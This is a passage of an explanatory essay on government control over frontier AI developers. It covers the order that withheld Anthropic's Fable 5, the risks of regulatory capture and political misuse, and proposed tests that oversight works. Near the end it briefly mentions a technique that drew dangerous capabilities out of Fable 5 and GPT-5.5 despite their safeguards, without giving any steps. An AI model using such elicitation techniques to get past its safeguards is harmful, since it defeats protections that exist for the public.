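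The objection is stronger when applied to who supplies the expertise. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic offered to contribute tests, tools and best practices that the government could apply to every developer. A regulator that accepted would be evaluating Anthropic with tests Anthropic had helped write, and a rival with a different approach to safety might fail them for no good reason. The government could avoid this by funding its own researchers and testing equipment and asking several competing groups to design the tests. Rejecting regulation altogether would leave the companies to write the rules themselves, as they are doing with their planned standards authority.

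### When the government wants the advantage too

A government that can stop a leading developer may prefer to use its models. Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The June order already lets the government see a covered model before other trusted partners do. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, and the NSA could benefit from a model that is good at breaking into computers. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but any such limits in the framework are secret.

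A government that can delay a release can also use that power to extract favours. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may begin with safety and end with control over what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who gives one party early access to the best models before an election and denies it to the other. The president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

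There is no evidence that either has happened, but Anthropic made the government substantial promises when it got its models back. It offered expanded early access, staff to work on "shared government priorities" and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this extends work that began long before June, and most of it could make the models safer. But Anthropic had just lost its newest product for almost three weeks, so it was in a poor position to bargain. If the government next asked for help with domestic surveillance, which Anthropic refused in February, the company would know that refusing might mean losing a product again.

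Bargains like this could gradually turn the state from a check on a company into its ally. People in other countries would have even less say in the result than Americans. Dean Ball pointed out that the June order kept even Britain from using the best American models. Conner asks whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies that might have tested the models themselves may be unable to.

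Despite the danger, leaving the companies unchecked would be unwise. A president faces elections, Congress and the courts, while a company's founders may face none of these. Anthropic can sue the Pentagon, and nonprofits can sue to obtain the framework. But these protections work only if judges and legislators can see what the government has done and act before its decision becomes irreversible.

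### What would show that the checks work

The clearest evidence would be an order that stopped a leading developer from training a model or using it internally, against its chief executive's wishes, with the embedded evaluators confirming that the work had stopped. If the company obeyed for several months while a competitor caught up, outsiders would have shown that they could overrule it on something it cared about more than a product launch. A regulator could test this before an emergency by ordering a short, unannounced halt to one large training run and having METR's staff check the computers.

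The regulator would then have to show that a court could overrule it. It would publish its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker, and a court with access to the secret evidence would review them within days. Occasional rulings for the company would be better evidence of accountability than a long series of government victories. Congress would need the full text of the rules, including the seven pages the White House has withheld.

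The most informative test of the government's motives would be whether it treats companies equally. Anthropic said in June that the technique used against Fable 5 could draw similar capabilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. The two models had different safeguards and the companies had different relations with the White House, so an outsider cannot tell which difference led to the different treatment. If a future regulator found the same flaw in two companies' models, it should impose the same restriction on both, even if only one company had accepted the Pentagon's terms for working with it.
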